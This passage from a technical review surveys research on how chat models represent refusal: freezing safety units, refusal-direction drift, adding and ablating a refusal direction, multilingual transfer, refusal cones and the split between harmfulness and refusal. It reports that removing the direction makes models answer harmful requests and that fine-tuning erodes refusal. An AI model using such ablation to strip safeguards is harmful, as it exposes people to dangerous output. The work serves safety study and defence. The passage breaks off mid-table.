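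The table gives their success rates for AdvBench requests after training on Dolly or Alpaca. The last column shows the result of freezing every safety unit and every mixed-role unit, together about 72% of Llama-2's units.

| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 7.5% of units frozen | All safety and mixed units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.19% | 5.3% | 2.96% | 2.1% |
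| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.19% | 11.92% | 3.65% | 2.88% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 1.54% | 14.24% | 11.2% | 10.95% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 1.54% | 61.15% | 51.38% | 40.58% |

Li and Kim conclude that freezing 7.5% of the units lets a model keep its safety while it learns a new task. Their conclusion fits Llama-2 fairly well, where freezing prevented 46% of the rise in successful harmful requests from training on Alpaca and 71% from training on Dolly. In Llama-3, freezing prevented only 24% and 16% of the rise, and more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded after training on Dolly.

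Li and Kim trained for twice as many epochs when units were frozen and reached the same or a lower training loss, so the benefit is unlikely to come from the model learning less. But they used 420 AdvBench requests to select the units, and the reported 0.19% matches one request out of the full collection of 520. The final test therefore probably included the requests used for selection. HEx-PHI, a separate benchmark, showed a similar pattern. After training on Dolly, freezing 7.5% of the units reduced the share of replies with the highest harm score from 18.78% to 10.6% in Llama-2 and from 37.2% to 28.2% in Llama-3.

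Because of limited computing power, Li and Kim froze the first 12 layers of Llama-3, which include six of its seven published safety layers. Fine-tuning on Dolly still eroded refusal badly, even with the selected units frozen as well. This suggests that protecting most of the safety layers is not enough in every training setup. The result does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, who left layers 0 to 5 trainable and found that freezing those layers alone made matters worse.

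Scattering alone cannot explain why the neurons from Wei and colleagues gave so little protection, since Li and Kim's units are scattered too. Li and Kim point out that the earlier method selected individual weights within each layer, while theirs compares whole units across the network. The training data also differed, so testing both selections on the same data would be a fairer comparison.

### Drift of the refusal direction

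Du and colleagues instead attribute the loss of refusal to changes in the refusal direction during fine-tuning. They computed the difference in means at each layer before training and at several points during it, and measured the drift by the cosine similarity between the old and new directions.

The refusal direction drifted in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2, even though the training data were harmless. It moved most during the first of the ten passes. The drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models and was greatest in the middle layers of Qwen2. The late layers of all three models changed substantially.

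Drift could stop a model from refusing if later components still respond to the old direction. In the ten-layer toy model from earlier, a harmful request produces a projection of 6 and refusal requires more than 4. If the signal keeps its length but rotates by $\theta$, its projection onto the old direction becomes $6\cos\theta$. The model stops refusing once the cosine similarity falls to 0.67, a rotation of about 48 degrees. If the later components adapt to the new direction, the same rotation has no effect.

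The drift may also result from lost refusal rather than cause it. Late activations largely determine the next token, so once a model begins to answer harmful requests, its late activations on them should look more like those on harmless requests. The difference in means would then change regardless of which layer the damage began in.

A newly computed vector may not control refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to update the refusal direction continually during safety training. The vector was very unstable and often failed to induce refusal when added or prevent it when removed, so the researchers fixed a direction before training instead. Older directions can also remain effective as the weights change. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested directions found at different stages of a safety training method. In the final Llama3-8B model, adding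 any one of five such directions reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, and three of them reduced it to below 10%. That training was meant to strengthen refusal, so older directions may not remain as effective after ordinary fine-tuning.

To test whether drift causes the loss of refusal, Du and colleagues tried to prevent it. Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the training objective:

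$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l,j} \left| z_{l,j} - z^{0}_{l,j} \right|$$

Here $z_{l,j}$ is the projection of answer token $j$ onto the original refusal direction at layer $l$, $z^{0}_{l,j}$ is its value before training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is averaged over the training examples. Because drift was fastest at the start, they also tried a stronger penalty only early in training. The table gives the average success rates of harmful requests.

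| Training method | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.12% | 5.73% | 18.91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.18% | 71.30% | 69.09% |
| Constant penalty | 28.82% | 62.70% | 36.27% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.49% | 37.88% | 33.52% |
| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 12.88% | 9.15% | 17.58% |

The penalty reduced the drift and the success rate of harmful requests, with almost no loss in reasoning accuracy. On Llama-2, the constant penalty protected refusal better than freezing the safety layers did. After fine-tuning on the same data, harmful requests succeeded 28.82% of the time with the penalty and 47.42% with frozen layers. The last row is weaker evidence about drift, because the safety examples help on their own. In Llama-2, they reduced the success rate to 35.27% without any penalty. Du and colleagues do not report this comparison for the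 other two models.

These results make drift a plausible cause, but the penalty may work by keeping the model's activations closer to their original values in general. A penalty along random directions would help separate the two effects, but the main comparison does not include one. Because the penalty acts at every layer, its success does not show where in the network the damaging changes occur.

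Lee and colleagues' experiment, which froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, does give some information about location. The frozen layers produced exactly the same activations as in the original model when given the same text, so any refusal direction computed there was also unchanged, yet the model stopped refusing. Copying in the original activations now restored refusal only from layers 27 and 28 onwards, instead of from layer 15. Training had evidently changed how the upper layers responded to the intact signal from the frozen layers.

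This could also explain why freezing the same band protects refusal in one experiment and fails in another. Mild training on harmless data may leave the upper layers able to use the band's signal, while enough harmful examples train them to ignore or cancel it. Measuring the projection onto the original refusal direction above the frozen layers would help distinguish the two. If the signal disappears there, later layers are cancelling it, and if it remains while the model answers harmful requests, they are ignoring it.

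## Adding and removing a single direction

Scaling, deleting or freezing a layer affects everything that layer does. Arditi and colleagues instead changed one component of the activations in 13 chat models by adding or removing the refusal direction. Li and colleagues also studied three of these models, and in all three the refusal direction comes from inside the safety layers. That agreement is suggestive, but it could be partly a coincidence.

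### Choosing the vector

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones came from three public collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca. For every layer $l$ and post-instruction token $i$, they computed a difference in means:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

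Llama-3's template has five post-instruction tokens, and the 8B model has 32 layers, so taking one vector per token at each layer gave 160 candidates. The researchers compared them on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, using the log-odds of a refusal token. A candidate qualified only if adding it raised the average log-odds on harmless instructions above zero and removing it left the model's first output token on those instructions nearly unchanged. From the candidates that qualified, they chose the one whose removal gave the lowest log-odds of refusal on harmful instructions.

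The search excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction near the end of the network may only represent the token "I". Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing that word without revealing how it decides to refuse. In a related check, Llama-3 8B with the chosen direction removed could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat the sentence.

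Because the last layers were excluded, the results cannot show whether vectors from those layers would have scored better. The exclusion may have mattered for Qwen 72B, whose vector came from layer 62, when the last permitted layer was 63.

The selection also depends on the first output token being a good sign of refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues tested this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), using 36,680 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The token "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies, and about 87% of the replies that began with "I" were refusals. The first token is therefore a good sign of refusal on such questions, though everyday requests may produce more compliant replies that start with "I".

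### What the two interventions did

To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues added the chosen vector $r$ at its source layer $l^*$, at every token position:

$$x^{(l^*)} \leftarrow x^{(l^*)} + r$$

To prevent refusal, they applied directional ablation at every layer and every position.

The researchers tested removing the vector on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. In Llama-3 8B, the share of refusals fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Removal also reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies in the other models. Adding the vector increased refusals on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, which the unaltered models rarely refused. The researchers used none of these test instructions to choose the vector.

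With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, and the stated reason was that yoga can be dangerous. It also refused to list some present continuous verbs, which its reply described as illegal and unethical. Arditi and colleagues leave open the possibility that the direction represents harm and that refusal follows from it. These replies fit that possibility, but their wording is weak evidence for it because stock refusals often mention harm.

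Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities, so a general loss of ability does not explain why the models stopped refusing. Scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average, although Qwen 7B and Yi 34B lost more on some of them. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, where the scores of all 13 models fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about alien ships, Llama-3 8B rejected the premise before the direction was removed and suggested motives for a cover-up afterward. The direction therefore seems to affect how a model responds to some dubious claims as well as to prohibited requests.

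### Whether the direction is necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Sufficiency was partly built into their search, because they accepted a vector only if adding it made refusal more likely than not on average. Such a vector might not have existed, but they found one in every model they tested.

The effect of adding the vector also varied widely between models. In Llama-3 8B, the average log-odds of refusal on the harmless validation instructions rose to 7.681, a refusal probability above 99.9%. In Llama-3 70B, they reached only 0.126, or about 53%, so the vector barely met the condition.

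Adding the vector is also sufficient for refusal only if the network's later layers can turn it into one. In Llama-3 8B, layers 12 to 31 still process the activation after the addition. The experiment shows that these layers can produce a refusal without any other sign of harm from the request, but it does not show that they are unimportant.

The evidence that the direction is necessary is strong for plain requests but weaker when Llama-2 has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request. Arditi and colleagues extracted their vectors using templates with no system prompt, then removed the direction and tested the models on 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. Without a system prompt, Llama-2 7B carried out 79.9% of the requests. With its default system prompt, which asks for safe and ethical answers, it carried out 22.6%. The rate fell from 61.0%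 to 6.9% in the 13B model and from 62.9% to 4.4% in the 70B model.

The content of the system prompt is not the whole explanation. Qwen 7B carried out 79.2% of the requests with its own minimal system prompt and 75.5% with Llama-2's. Across 12 system prompts, Llama-2 7B carried out an average of 30.0% of the requests (standard deviation 23.3 points), and Qwen 7B carried out 76.7% (standard deviation 5.9 points).

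When Llama-2 has a system prompt, something other than the direction that Arditi and colleagues extracted evidently keeps many replies safe, so that direction is not necessary for safe behaviour in every context. The system prompt may activate a second direction, or it may change the direction that carries refusal, in which case a vector extracted with the prompt in place might work better.

Removing a direction can show that refusal depends on it, but not that it represents the final decision to refuse. Middle layers might write a signal that a request is harmful, which later layers convert into a refusal along other directions. Removing the harm signal would then stop refusal completely, even though the signal is an early step.

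### Source layers and safety layers

The table gives the source layer of each model's vector. The last two columns show the average log-odds of a refusal token on the validation instructions. Negative values mean the model is more likely to answer than refuse.

| Model | Source layer | Share of depth | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% | −4.415 | 1.641 |
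| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% | −5.355 | 1.107 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% | −5.085 | 1.606 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | −4.246 | 1.885 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | −6.693 | 1.968 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% | −11.14 | 1.865 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | −14.435 | 6.709 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | −12.239 | 6.851 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | −5.295 | 5.941 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | −4.377 | 2.794 |
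| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | −4.565 | 5.191 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | −9.715 | 7.681 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | −7.839 | 0.126 |

Li and colleagues located safety layers in three of these models, Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B. Their fourth model, Phi-3-mini, is not in Arditi and colleagues' set.

Both groups number the layers from 0, but Arditi and colleagues read the residual stream at the start of a layer and Li and colleagues read it at the end, so the same layer number refers to different points in the two sets of results. In Arditi and colleagues' numbering, a vector with source layer 12 contains the output of layers 0 to 11 but not layer 12.

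| Model | Safety layers | Source layer of the vector | Layers that have already written | Safety layers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 6–12 | 12 | 0–11 | 6 of 7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 6–14 | 14 | 0–13 | 8 of 9 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 10 | 0–9 | 4 of 6 |

In all three models, the best vector comes from a point where most of the safety layers have written to the residual stream but at least one has not. If the safety layers produce the refusal signal, it should become usable at roughly this point.

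The two groups also used different prompts and took activations from different tokens. Li and colleagues used the final colon of a shared template. Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the token that closes the user's turn in Llama-3 8B, the last template token in Llama-2 7B and the second-to-last in Gemma 2B. A signal can reach these positions at different layers, although the choice of template made little difference to Li and colleagues' activation comparison.

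Three matches are limited evidence. If the search were equally likely to pick any permitted layer, it would land among the safety layers 7 times in 26 for Llama-3 8B, 9 in 26 for Llama-2 7B and 6 in 15 for Gemma 2B, so all three would match by chance 3.7% of the time. But both methods tend to favour the middle of a network. If the search picked only from the middle half of the layers, the chance of three matches would rise to 9.1%. The three results are also not fully independent, because two of the models come from the same developer.

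The band account also does not require the source layer to be inside the band. If the safety layers write a direction that later layers leave in place, as in case A of the toy model, a vector from a later layer could work just as well. It would count against the account if the best vector came from before the band, but this did not happen in any of the three models. A stronger test would compare the candidates from every layer. If the safety layers write most of the signal, vectors from before them should have little effect, and the effect should increase sharply across the band.

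Source layers vary too much across the full set of models to support a single rule about depth. They range from 26% to 78% of the way through the network, and both the earliest and the latest are in 80-layer models. Within the Llama-2 family, the source layer is at 44% of the depth in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 26% in the 70B model. If the safety layers of Llama-2 7B kept their relative position in the 13B model, they would run from about layer 8 to layer 18, well before the 13B model's source layer at 26. Li and colleagues did not examine any model with more than 8 billion parameters, so there are no measured safety layers to compare with the larger models' source layers.

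All six Qwen and Yi vectors come from the second half of the network, compared with two of the seven Gemma and Llama vectors. The developers of Qwen and Yi aligned their models by fine-tuning, while Google and Meta aligned Gemma and Llama by preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of several replies is better. The alignment method might affect where the clearest refusal signal appears, but the two groups also differ in training data and design.

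### The same direction in other languages

If the direction represents refusal in general, a vector extracted from English requests should also work in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate. They extracted vectors in much the same way and tested each language on 572 harmful requests. They then translated the replies back into English and scored them with WildGuard, a model that classifies refusals.

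Removing the English refusal direction made every model tested answer many more harmful requests in every language. Removing a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai requests also reduced refusals in the other languages. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B then typically answered about 90% or more of harmful requests.

Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. With the English vector added, Gemma-2-9B answered none of the harmful requests in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 58% to 28%.

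Wang and colleagues also found that the vectors from different languages were roughly parallel at the layer where the vectors worked best. They attribute the weaker refusal in some languages to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and rises as two groups of points become more compact and further apart. The table compares the score with the share of harmful requests that two unaltered models answered.

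| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B, silhouette score | Gemma-2-9B, requests answered | Gemma-2-9B, silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

Gemma answers more harmful requests in exactly the languages with lower scores. The explanation fits Llama poorly. German has the lowest score of the five languages, yet Llama refuses almost as reliably in German as in English. Yoruba has the second-highest score but by far the weakest refusal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's score is misleading because its harmful requests form a compact group close to the harmless ones.

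The results across 14 languages make it unlikely that the direction depends on particular English words. But they are not 14 independent confirmations of the direction account, because the requests in every language were translations of the same set, and multilingual models may convert other languages into partly shared internal representations before the source layer. The results are also compatible with the band account, because safety layers could write the same signal for a harmful request in any language.

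### Comparing the direction across layers

The phrase "a single direction" could mean that one vector is enough to control refusal, or that the network represents refusal along the same direction at every layer. Arditi and colleagues support the first claim with their main experiments. They do not report cosine similarities between the difference-in-means vectors of different layers, which would test the second claim more directly.

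They compared removing the direction at every layer with subtracting the vector $r$ only at its source layer, at every token position. The table gives the results for Llama-3 8B. The loss in the last column measures how poorly the model predicts text that the unaltered model wrote in reply to harmless instructions, so lower is better.

| Intervention | Replies that refuse | Replies rated safe | Loss on the model's own text |
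|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Direction removed at every layer | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Vector subtracted at layer 12 | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |

Subtracting the direction at one layer prevented refusal as effectively as removing it at all layers, and the two methods were about equally effective in the other models. This contradicts a common reading of the design, that inducing refusal takes one layer but preventing it requires all of them. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite Arditi and colleagues for this claim.

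The single-layer result also suggests that layers 12 to 31 of Llama-3 8B do not rebuild the refusal signal on their own. However, subtracting a fixed amount can push an activation's projection well below its normal value for a harmless request, in which case later layers would have to write more than usual to restore refusal. The experiment in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* avoided this problem by removing the direction at layer 15 alone, which sets every activation's projection there to zero. Later layers still did not restore refusal.

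The higher loss comes from the same difference. Subtracting the vector brings the average harmful activation down to the harmless average, but it also moves harmless activations just as far, into a range they do not normally reach. A loss of 0.195 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 82%. Removal lowered this to 81%, and subtraction to 64%.

Wang and colleagues found indirect evidence that the refusal direction changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared each language's chosen direction with the difference in means for other languages at every layer. The similarity peaked around layer 12, but it would have stayed high in later layers if the difference in means pointed the same way throughout the network.

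The original signal can survive in later layers even when the similarity is lower. Suppose the difference between harmful and harmless requests is $(6, 0)$ at layer 12, and later layers add $(0, 8)$ as they prepare different opening words. The late difference is then $(6, 8)$, with length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the earlier one. The original component of 6 is intact, and later layers can still use it. However, removing the direction of $(6, 8)$ from the layer-12 activation would leave 3.84 of the original 6, so a vector taken from late in the network may be less effective in the middle.

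Epifantsev and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer and measured how closely activations lined up with it. They compared requests that a model refused with requests it answered, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The direction was strongest at layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 16 in Qwen3-8B. Layer 11 is close to Wang and colleagues' peak in the same Llama model and to Arditi and colleagues' source layer in Llama-3 8B. It also falls within the safety layers that Li and colleagues found in Llama-3 8B.

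They then used a tuned lens to find the layers at which the refusal token became probable. This method resembles the logit lens, but first applies a trained linear transformation to each layer's activation to make it comparable with the final layer's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the refusal token rose gradually from layer 11 to layer 25, and in Qwen3-8B it rose from layer 16 to layer 35. In both models, the rise began at the layer where the direction was strongest. This suggests that later layers turn the signal into the first word of the reply, although the timing alone does not prove that they use this particular direction.

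Epifantsev and colleagues also asked the same hazardous questions in two formats. For some of these questions, Llama-3.1-8B usually refused the open version but almost never refused the multiple-choice version. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity of this subset with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice format, compared with about 0.03 for benign requests. Since the topics were the same in both formats, the direction appears to track whether the model will refuse more closely than how dangerous the topic is. But changing the format also changed the instructions and the end of the prompt, which could have lowered the similarity too. In Qwen3-8B the similarities were close to zero in both formats, and only 67 questions had produced any refusals, so the evidence comes almost entirely from Llama.

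## Tests that find more than one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed each refusal direction from harmful requests, but models decline requests for other reasons too. A text-only model cannot transcribe a recording, and no model can correct an essay that the user forgot to attach. Researchers later found that these refusals have their own directions, and that even refusing a harmful request can involve more than one direction.

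### Refusals for different reasons

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven categories of request that a model should not simply fulfil. Six involve safety or content policy, such as requests for hate speech or for professional advice the model is not qualified to give. Four cover requests the model cannot fulfil: "unsupported" requests exceed its abilities, "humanizing" ones treat it as a person, "incomplete" ones leave out needed information, and "indeterminate" ones are too ambiguous to answer. The researchers label the last category "over-refusal", but its direction contrasts unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones.

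Each category's direction was the difference in means between 32 prompts of that category and 32 benign prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from repeated samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.97, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

They then added each direction to the activations at several strengths. In a separate experiment, they removed one safety direction and tested, in each category, 47 prompts that Gemma had refused. The table gives the results for Gemma.

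| Requests used for the direction | Cosine with the general safety direction | Harmless prompts refused, strength 30 | Harmless prompts refused, strength 100 | Refusals left after removing a safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 59% | 100% | 11% |
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 0.66 | 56% | 100% | 15% |
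| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe, with harmless look-alikes | 0.63 | 65% | 98% | 4% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.51 | 82% | 100% | 6% |
| Indeterminate | 0.31 | 40% | 90% | 45% |
| Unsupported | 0.30 | 38% | 96% | 45% |
| Humanizing | 0.23 | 38% | 97% | 45% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 38% | 88% | 34% |

At strength 100, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts and most harmless ones. The researchers describe this as a shared control knob, but almost any two directions will look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. At strength 30, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% across directions, and the researchers acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths.

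The absolute refusal rates may not be reliable. The researchers chose harmless test prompts so that the unaltered model would refuse exactly half of them, but with a refusal direction added at strength 10, the model refused only 20% to 29%. Adding a refusal direction should not halve over-refusal, so this series may have used different prompts or scoring.

The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. With the humanizing or unsupported direction added, Gemma cited a limit on its abilities in every refusal. With the incomplete direction, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of replies. The differences were less clear in Llama-3-8B, where the humanizing direction most often produced safety refusals.

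To check that the directions did not just reflect topic, the researchers rewrote the prompts behind some of them to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities increased the number of refusals citing those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals had smaller effects, and two others had none.

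The last column of the table is the best evidence against the claim that one direction is necessary for all refusal. Removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left 34% to 45% of the refusals in the four non-safety categories. Arditi and colleagues, however, studied only harmful requests. The result hardly affects the band account, because the experiment did not test which layers produce these signals. The researchers who ran the experiment say they used the interventions to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, "rather than to establish causal mediation", so their results do not show that a model normally refuses through each of these directions.

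### How different vectors can have the same effect

Suppose later layers cause a refusal whenever the activation's first coordinate exceeds 3. The unit vectors $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $w = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ are about 69 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.36, but adding 10 times either one to an activation of zero raises the first coordinate to 6 and causes a refusal. The other coordinates could affect the refusal's wording.

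A unit vector with a first coordinate of 0.3 would need a strength above 10 to cause a refusal, while $u$ and $w$ need a strength above 5. At strength 7, only $u$ and $w$ cause a refusal, but at strength 20 all three vectors do, which resembles the pattern in Gemma.

Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding it. If a harmful request produces the activation $(6, 0, 0)$, ablating $u$ leaves $(3.84, -2.88, 0)$. The first coordinate remains above 3, so the model still refuses. Adding a vector can therefore cause refusal even if removing it does not prevent refusal.

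The category directions in Gemma behaved similarly. Removing any one of them stopped at most 14% of refusals on a combined set of prompts. However, poor estimates of the directions may explain some of these failures. Removing the direction built from general safety prompts stopped only 2% of refusals, while removing one built from selected prompts in the same source dataset stopped 76%.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also includes in its main results a direction built from all eleven categories, which stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. The detailed results show that these figures come from the best of several ways of building the direction. Directions that sampled the eleven categories evenly stopped an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. The evidence for a common component is therefore weaker than the main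 results suggest.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for structure shared across categories. These networks split an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. Such long lists may include many features that barely distinguish the two kinds of prompt, which could inflate the overlap. Comparing the ten top-ranked features that the researchers used for steering would be more informative.

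### Cones of refusal directions

Even for harmful requests alone, more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effects instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce an error. The error was low if adding the vector made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

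Removing the optimised directions had smaller side effects than removing the difference in means. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 before any intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means removed and 56.7 with the optimised direction removed. Some of the side effects that Arditi and colleagues found may therefore come from how they estimated the direction rather than from refusal itself.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of effective directions. A refusal cone with $N$ dimensions contains every combination of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors with non-negative weights, except zero:

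$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\middle|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Negative weights are excluded because they could reverse a vector's effect. Researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The least effective directions became weaker as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their residual streams have more dimensions.

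A three-dimensional cone can surround a single direction that controls refusal, so finding a cone does not by itself prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends on the projection onto one direction $c = (1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. The three coordinate axes are perpendicular, but each has a projection of about 0.58 onto $c$. Adding enough of any axis, or of any non-negative combination of them, therefore causes a refusal.

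Ablation limits this explanation. If the activation is $6c$, removing one axis lowers the projection onto $c$ from 6 to 4, and refusal stops only if the threshold is at least 4. In the same construction with five dimensions, removing one axis leaves 80% of the projection. The axes are the least effective directions in the cone to ablate, and they become less effective as dimensions are added. This matches the decline in the experiments and Wollschläger and colleagues' observation that the basis vectors tend to fail first.

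### Perpendicular directions that interact

Removing a direction from an activation leaves the activation's projection onto any perpendicular direction unchanged at that point in the network, but it can change that projection in later layers. Suppose the refusal signal at a middle layer is $(6, 0)$, and a later layer copies the first coordinate into the second, giving $(6, 6)$. If an experimenter removes the first direction before the copy, the second coordinate stays at zero. The signal along the second direction therefore depends on the first, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

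Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in real models. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then removed one of the two and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at every layer. Removing either direction reduced this similarity in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study:

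$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation after removing $\mu$ throughout the network. The search penalised deviations from these equations on harmful requests at the last token. It found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other, and removing any of them reduced refusal more than removing a random vector. Directions found later in the search were weaker.

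In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once had a greater effect, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means vector. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce this improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms.

Their result shows that the difference in means does not capture everything that controls refusal, but several directions could still contribute to one final decision. In the three-axis example, removing one, two and three axes leaves projections of 4, 2 and 0 onto $c$, so the effect also accumulates even though only $c$ matters. The model may also rarely use an optimised direction, the same problem Wang and Veitch raised about optimised edits. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by finding changes to the prompt that reduced activation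 along one of the directions, which shows that ordinary input can affect it. They also acknowledge that they trained every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

These experiments weaken the strong direction claim, especially when the direction is taken to be the difference in means. They have little effect on the band account, because a band could write several refusal signals. The interaction between perpendicular directions also suggests that later layers do more than carry one signal to the output.

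### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, not the Zhao group that deleted layers) compares the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template. The model can draw on the whole request at both positions, but only the second comes after the template tokens that close the user's turn. When the researchers left these tokens out, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama-3-8B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2-7B and from 100% to 85% in Llama-2-7B.

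To find out what each position represents, they used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. These cases separate harmfulness from refusal, which normally occur together. For each activation $h$, they computed

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is an average activation for requests that the model had handled correctly. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests.

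At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had positive scores and harmless requests that it refused had negative scores, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed and the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

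A related test gives weaker support to the idea that models detect harm even when they answer. Zhao and colleagues averaged across layers the scores at the end of each request, then used the averages to classify requests. This method correctly classified 94% of answered harmful requests in Llama-2, but only 59% in Llama-3 and 55% in Qwen2. Llama-3 and Qwen2 may have answered many of these requests because they did not detect the harm.

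The researchers also computed a difference in means at each position, giving a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity in Llama-2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, with refusal rates peaking at 94% at layer 9 for the harmfulness direction and 100% at layer 11 for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

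To separate the two effects, they added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A stronger judgement of harm should produce "Certainly", while a general tendency to refuse should produce "No". The table shows the results for Qwen2, and the other models behaved similarly.

| Request | Intervention | Answer without intervention | Effect |
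|---|---|---|---|
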